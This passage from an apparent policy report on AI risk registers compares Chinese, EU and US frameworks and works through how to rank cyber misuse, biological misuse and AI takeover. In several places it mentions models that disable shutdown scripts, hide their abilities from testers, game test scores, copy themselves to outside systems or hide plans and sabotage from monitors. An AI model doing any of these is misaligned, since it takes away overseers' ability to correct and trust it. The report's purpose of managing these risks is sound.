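China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published an AI safety framework every year since 2024. It released the third version on 14 September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua. The framework is non-binding guidance. In an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company's conduct. The new version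 puts more emphasis on grading risks and matching safeguards to the grade, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats human control as worth protecting for its own sake. One of its five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times, and its preface warns that self-improving AI systems could develop faster than people can predict or manage. It also calls for prompt action against risks to people's rights, the public interest, national security and human survival, but does not rank them.

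The grading principles in the framework's first appendix are based on three dimensions: where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The 2025 version used the same dimensions. It sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

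These dimensions describe an AI application, but a register entry describes an event, so the dimensions are awkward to apply to the three invented entries. An analyst can instead grade the application behind each entry. The takeover entry would probably get the highest grade, since it involves very capable systems that run power grids and factories across the world. The agents in the hospital attack would also get a high grade because they can plan and act without help, many people use similar agents, and the target is a critical service. The biological attack might begin with an ordinary chatbot that answers students' questions. It has many users, but it could get the lowest grade of the three because it looks less intelligent than an agent and its usual setting is harmless. Biological misuse nevertheless causes about 20 times as many expected deaths as the hospital attack.

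If all three entries concerned the same general-purpose model, the analyst might give it a single grade that shows none of the differences between the entries. The grade would still help a regulator decide which companies to inspect, because capability, setting and scale are easier to observe than the chance of a disaster.

A separate Chinese draft standard comes closer to a risk register. According to China Briefing, it grades risks by probability and severity on five levels, covers harms ranging from damage to computer systems to ethical problems, and uses the strictest applicable level as the overall grade. The Delphi study's severity scale has a similar rule. The drawback of this rule here is that an application at the top level for one kind of harm would get the same overall grade as one at the top level for all of them.

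TC260's classification also spreads loss of control over several headings. Models that disable shutdown scripts, hide their abilities from testers or break into outside systems to improve their test scores appear under risks inherent in the technology. AI agents that launch cyber attacks on their own while doing a legitimate task appear under risks from applications, in the same subsection as criminals who use AI to attack networks. The possibility that AI escapes human control altogether appears under wider effects on society. This arrangement helps engineers find the right safeguard, but anyone copying it into a register would have to group the loss-of-control entries together before comparing them with misuse.

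The term "loss of control" can mislead. The 2025 framework warned of a "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists might obtain through AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In this report, that counts as misuse. The framework discussed the loss of human control over advanced AI separately.

### Proposals for the whole United States

Some federal proposals would treat loss of control more independently than the state laws do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. It lists loss of control among the "adverse AI incidents" the tests should cover, alongside weaponisation by hostile groups and threats to critical infrastructure, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. But it does not weigh these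 incidents against each other.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, proposes a single hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. A common scale could fix a problem with OpenAI's tiers, where the same number means different things for different risks, but someone would have to decide what degree of lost control is as bad as a given number of deaths. Putting a model that can evade shutdown on the same level as one that can help a novice make a pathogen would imply such a judgment, even if the scale's designers never stated it.

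A hazard scale would also need to be combined with likelihoods, because two dangers on the same level could warrant very different funding if one were a hundred times as likely to cause a disaster.

### What a common floor hides

The table compares the four regimes that have reached a final text.

| Regime | Severity floor | Is loss of control a harm in itself? | Must developers rank misuse against loss of control? | Status in December 2026 |
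|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Significant impact, with no number | Yes | No, but they must judge overall risk | Voluntary way to comply with a law the Commission can enforce |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No, though some control-related incidents have lower triggers | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
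| China's Framework 3.0 | Grades based on setting, intelligence and scale | Yes | No | Guidance |

A numerical floor like California's has advantages for a legislature. A court can determine whether 51 people died, but it would struggle to decide whether a company had correctly estimated 5,000 expected deaths a year. The floor also stops a developer from planning for weapons and ignoring loss of control, because both are listed and face the same test. Legislators who disagree about whether takeover is likely can still agree that a company should have a plan for a model that evades control and kills more than 50 people.

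The agreement is incomplete because a risk must also be "foreseeable and material". SB 53 sets no probability threshold for those words, so developers who disagree about how likely a takeover is may also disagree about whether it is foreseeable. A developer that put the yearly chance of takeover at one in a thousand would probably include it, while one that put the chance at one in ten million might argue that it was not foreseeable.

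The law does not distinguish between incidents above its threshold. An accident that kills 51 people and the extinction of humanity both count as catastrophic, although extinction kills about 160 million times as many. The law also does not add together separate incidents below the threshold, so a hundred attacks that each killed 40 people would cause 4,000 deaths without any of them counting as catastrophic.

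A floor can also reverse priorities if a developer tries to minimise the chance that any event passes it. The table assumes that the hospital attack's financial losses count.

| Invented entry | Yearly chance of passing the floor | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 30% | 246 |
| Biological misuse | 0.25% | 5,000 |
| AI takeover | 0.025% if only deaths count, up to 0.1% if lost property counts too | 2 million |

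Suppose the developer can take only one of two measures. One would cut the chance of the hospital attack from 30% to 29%, and the other would remove all risk of biological misuse and takeover. The hospital measure lowers the combined chances by one percentage point and the other by at most 0.35 points, so the developer would choose the hospital measure and prevent about 8 expected deaths a year instead of about 2 million.

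A legislature could avoid this by keeping the floor and adding bands above it, for example at 50,000 deaths and at 50 million, with a top band for extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The bands would separate the biological attack from takeover, which Britain's National Risk Register could not do with its open-ended top level. Legislators would also have to decide whether a takeover in which nobody dies belongs in the same band as extinction. None of the four regimes asks for such bands, so a developer that wants them has to add them to its own register. If it uses California's definition to rate severity instead, every entry that meets the definition will have the same severity, and the developer will be able to rank those entries only by likelihood.

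## Turning the register into decisions and checking it for distortion

A developer reduces a risk by paying for specific measures, such as a filter or a more secure server. The largest risk in a register may be one that nobody knows how to reduce, or one for which the cheap measures are already in place. For his 2013 dissertation at RAND's graduate school, *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology*, Russell Lundberg asked members of the public to rank ten threats to the United States. He concluded that priorities should depend on which policies reduce risk most for a given cost, not on which risks cause the most concern.

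For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts named the ten most important areas of work on AI security and the ten most cost-effective. The second list favours areas that are important relative to the effort they need and to how much others are already doing. A ranking of risks resembles the first list, so using it to set a budget requires adding those two factors.

Surveys of whole risks don't provide enough detail for a budget. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues estimated that pragmatic efforts would lower average severity by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the risk. The more severe risks tended to fall further, but Saeri and colleagues note that they also had more room to fall. The estimates combine all pragmatic efforts, so they can't show what one filter or one security upgrade would achieve. An analyst needs to know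 where a measure acts to estimate its effect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends breaking cyber attacks into steps to find the bottlenecks. If an attack needs every step to succeed, halving the chance of success at any one step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, so the developer can look for the step that is cheapest to block.

### Two measures at the same price

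Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on one of two measures. A misuse filter would cut the biological risk by 10%. Better security for the model's weights would cut it by 5%, because some attackers would otherwise use a stolen copy without safeguards. Better security would also cut the takeover risk by 0.05%, because it would make it harder for an AI system to copy itself to outside computers.

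| Measure | Biological deaths prevented per year | Takeover deaths prevented per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Better security for weights | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |

Better security prevents more expected deaths than the filter, although it is only half as effective against biological misuse and removes only 0.05% of the takeover risk. The table leaves out cyber misuse, where even a 5% cut would prevent only about 12 expected deaths. A measure is not necessarily the best choice because it addresses the largest risk. For example, a third measure that cut the takeover risk by 0.01% would prevent 200 expected deaths, fewer than the filter.

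If the developer can afford both measures, the combined benefit is slightly less than the sum of the two because they overlap. The filter leaves 90% of the biological risk, so the other measure's 5% reduction prevents 225 expected deaths rather than 250, and the two measures together prevent 1,725. Cox also criticises ranking systems for failing to diversify. Two monitors that read a model's written reasoning could both fail if the model learned to hide its plans from them. A developer that especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes might replace one monitor with a different kind of safeguard, even if the replacement prevented slightly fewer deaths on average.

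### Reporting the switching point

A switching value is the value one assumption would have to reach to change the decision. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, tells officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer and report them with the results. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes a project with an estimated initial cost of £2 million. The switching value for that cost is £2.582 million, 29% above the estimate, because beyond that point the project's costs would exceed its benefits.

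For the two AI measures, let *p* be the yearly probability of takeover. A takeover kills 2 billion people on average, so better security prevents

250 + 0.0005 × 2 billion × *p* = 250 + 1,000,000 × *p*

expected deaths a year. This equals the filter's 500 when *p* is 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. Below that, the filter is better. The developer can calculate switching points for the other uncertain numbers in the same way and print them beside the ranking. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

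| Assumption | Register's estimate | The filter ranks first if the true figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 1 in 1,000 a year | Below 1 in 4,000 |
| Chance of a biological attack | 1 in 400 a year | Above 1 in 100 |
| Cut in takeover risk from better security | 0.05% | Below 0.0125% |

The developer's leaders now only have to agree on whether the probability of takeover is above 1 in 4,000. That may still be hard, since the plausible range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. But wrongly choosing the filter could be much worse than wrongly choosing better security. At the bottom of the range, better security would prevent 240 fewer deaths than the filter, but at the top it would prevent 9,750 more. Leaders who can't decide therefore have some reason to choose security, provided they believe it would cut the takeover risk by about 0.05%.

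HM Treasury also suggests using switching values for benefits that nobody can price. Suppose no one would die in a takeover. Better security would then be as good as the filter if permanent loss of control were one sixteenth as bad for each person as death. The leaders can discuss whether it is at least that bad without choosing an exact figure.

US officials have used a similar method for terrorism, where the probability of an attack is also uncertain. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a proposed rule on the documents that travellers must show at US land borders. They estimated terrorism losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, so the rule had to reduce the risk by 7% to 13% to cover its cost. If the losses were half as large, it would have to reduce the risk by 14% to 26%.

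LaTourrette and Willis point out that such a calculation gives the reduction a rule needs to achieve, not the reduction it will achieve. They also warn that terrorists may respond to better security at one target by attacking another. Similarly, if people blocked by a filter can use another company's model, the filter's 10% has to be a cut in the whole risk, not in the number of dangerous answers from one chatbot.

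The owners of a measure may also overestimate its benefits. HM Treasury requires officials to adjust for optimism, preferably using the errors in their past forecasts. A developer could do this for filters but has no past forecast errors to use for takeover. Halving both benefits would still leave better security ahead, by 625 to 250. If only the takeover benefit were too high, it would have to be four times too high for the two measures to tie.

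HM Treasury also advises officials to use summary figures only to compare options that have the same objective. Comparing the filter with better security meets that condition if the developer's aim is to prevent deaths from AI, but not if its leaders have set separate goals for misuse and loss of control.

A developer could also use these calculations to justify making one risk worse. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which can allow a new risk if the organisation has achieved equal or greater reductions elsewhere. Suppose a developer relaxes its biology filter, adding 1,000 expected deaths a year, and adds monitoring that it believes cuts the takeover risk by 0.1%, preventing 2,000 expected deaths a year. The exchange saves lives overall only if the yearly chance of takeover is above 1 in 2,000, and nobody can measure the 0.1%. A cautious regulator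 would reject such an exchange unless it still saved lives overall at the low end of the takeover range. This exchange would be rejected, because at the low end the monitoring would prevent only 20 expected deaths a year.

### A procedure for groups

People who disagree about the weight of different harms may still be able to rank risks together. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, developed a procedure for this and built a test case with 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. The version that Lundberg used for homeland security has five steps:

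1. Specialists summarise every risk in the same format. Lundberg's summaries were four pages long and began with a table of 17 attributes, including average deaths per year, deaths in the worst single event and the quality of scientific understanding.
2. Each participant reads the summaries and ranks the risks alone.
3. Each participant ranks the attributes by importance. The organisers use the answers to calculate a second ranking of the risks, and the participant considers why it differs from the first.
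4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
5. Each participant makes a final ranking, which can depart from the group's.

In Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, 218 risk managers ranked the school risks. Their rankings by overall judgement were reasonably consistent with those based on attributes. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This is encouraging for a committee that can't agree on how much weight to give human control. But consistency and agreement were lower for a set of high-variance risks, and takeover, with its very wide range, may be even harder to rank.

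Lundberg's 26 participants met in three groups in 2012, for five to six hours each. Agreement rose in all three. The average correlation between two participants' rankings (1 means an identical order, 0 means no relationship) went from 0.29 to 0.77 in one group, from 0.44 to 0.54 in another and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the third. The smallest rise could be due to chance. Participants were generally satisfied with their group's ranking, scoring it 4.8 out of 6. Overall, they ranked pandemic influenza first, followed by hurricanes and earthquakes, with anthrax attacks ninth and cyber attacks last. That order is a poor guide to AI misuse today, because the participants were not a representative sample and the summaries described the threats of 2012.

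The groups disagreed most about nuclear terrorism, ranking it first, third and sixth. Some participants argued that only a state had ever used nuclear weapons, and only in war. Others replied that weapons keep advancing and that terrorists would eventually get a nuclear weapon. People discussing AI takeover could easily divide in the same way, and the register should then record both positions instead of averaging them into one that nobody holds.

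Later studies also support the method. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared the method's results with a nationally representative survey and found the deliberative rankings better informed, with less evidence of bias. In *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks*, agreement also rose among Chinese participants, and cultural differences did not substantially affect how well the method worked.

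The group can agree and still be wrong, because everyone reads the same summaries. An error in the takeover summary could lead them all to the same wrong ranking. One precaution is to have a sceptic of takeover risk and a believer in it write that summary together.

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the risks are. When the US Department of Homeland Security ranked cross-border threats, from terrorism to invasive species, officials needed to know which ones stood out. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, they added a step that turned the ranking into a ratio scale, on which a risk that scores 10 is ten times as large as one that scores 1. An AI developer would need that step too. Because these studies ranked only hazards, the developer should then have the group rank the measures as well.

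### A filled-in page

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend making one person responsible for each risk and stating how much of that risk the organisation will tolerate. They prefer a limit on probability times severity, but accept a limit on the probability of a described scenario when severity is hard to measure. They also pair warning signs with safeguards, so that if a model reaches a certain score on a test, its safeguards must meet a certain standard. The sample page applies these ideas to the invented entries.

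| Field | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of cybersecurity | Head of biosecurity | Head of AI control |
| Chance per year (range) | 30% (20% to 45%) | 0.25% (0.05% to 1.2%) | 0.1% (0.001% to 1%) |
| Evidence | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Expected deaths per year, including converted losses | 246 | 5,000 | 2 million |
| Weighted score, with biological misuse set to 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1,200 |
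| Yearly chance of an existential outcome | None | None | 0.1% |
| Score on a five-by-five matrix | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Limit | 300 expected deaths a year | 4,000 expected deaths a year | 0.05% a year, or 1 million expected deaths |
| Warning sign | Model completes a simulated attack on a supplier | Model matches top virologists on a laboratory test | Model hides sabotage from monitors in a test |
| Safeguard then required | Filter blocks 99% of test attacks | Filter blocks 99% of dangerous test requests | Monitors catch 99% of planted sabotage |
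| Next measure to consider | Recovery drills with suppliers | Misuse filter | Better security for weights |

In the weighted score, permanent loss of human control counts as half as bad as human extinction. With that weight, takeover ranks first by expected deaths, weighted score and chance of an existential outcome. It ranks last only in the matrix, and an organisation that has to use a matrix should print the matrix score beside the others to make the reversal obvious.

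The page also shows that the limits allow takeover 250 times as many expected deaths as biological misuse, which somebody now has to justify. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards don't require a single value for each risk. A single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is, especially when people use it to compare different fields or divide resources.

### Checks for a reviewer

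Someone reviewing a register can test it by changing one feature at a time and watching the results.

| Check | Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the ceiling of the top severity band | Two entries change places | The scale treats very different disasters as equal |
| Merge or split entries | Ranks change although the total risk does not | Some entries are much broader than others |
| Divide the takeover probability by 100 | A different measure comes first, or no score changes at all | A missing switching point, or a score that ignores evidence |
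| Remove one attribute | A score falls although other columns still cover the same harm | Double counting |
| Compare the register with incident logs and earlier drafts | A known danger has no row, or its row is blank | Someone dropped it because nobody could measure it |

Suppose a register counts every disaster that kills more than 10 million people as 10 million deaths. Takeover then scores 2,500 expected deaths a year, half as many as biological misuse. Raising the ceiling to 100 million gives takeover a score of 25,000, five times that of biological misuse, although neither risk has changed. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that ranking in words or bands can hide important differences when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so the reviewer should check the top band most carefully.

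If an analyst divides biological misuse into 25 entries, one for each pathogen, and each has 200 expected deaths a year, every entry ranks below cyber misuse at 246, even though together they total 5,000. Ranking safety measures instead of entries reduces this problem. A filter that cuts the risk from every pathogen by 10% prevents 500 expected deaths a year, however many rows the analyst uses.

Dividing the takeover probability by 100 lowers it to 0.001% a year. Takeover still has more expected deaths than biological misuse, at 20,000, but better security for weights now prevents only 260, so the filter becomes the better purchase. A reviewer who checked only the ranking of risks would miss this. Takeover's matrix score stays the same, and takeover would still get the whole budget under strict priority, which is the other symptom to look for.

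Reviewers can check for double counting by removing one column at a time and recalculating the score. Suppose the cyber entry has one column for financial losses and another for business interruption, and both include the same $8 billion. The entry scores 486 expected deaths, and removing either column lowers the score to 246, even though the other column still covers the full loss. The same test can show that an entry's score depends on a single column. If a register assumes that nobody dies in a takeover, removing the column for human control reduces takeover's severity to zero. Takeover's ranking then depends entirely on that column's weight, so the reviewer should ask who chose it.

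Missing risks are the hardest fault to find, because a reviewer can't change a number that isn't there. Each deleted or blank row should have a written reason, and a risk with no reliable test should get a wide range rather than be deleted. Ziosi and colleagues observe that discrimination and human-rights harms are hard to capture in clear estimates, and that loss of control lacks historical data, so these are good places to start looking. The reviewer can then calculate how large a missing risk would have to be to change the budget. Suppose a $10 million project would cut the risk from autonomous replication by 1%. It would prevent more deaths than better security for model weights if autonomous replication caused more than 125,000 expected deaths a year. The developer's staff can at least debate whether the risk is that large.
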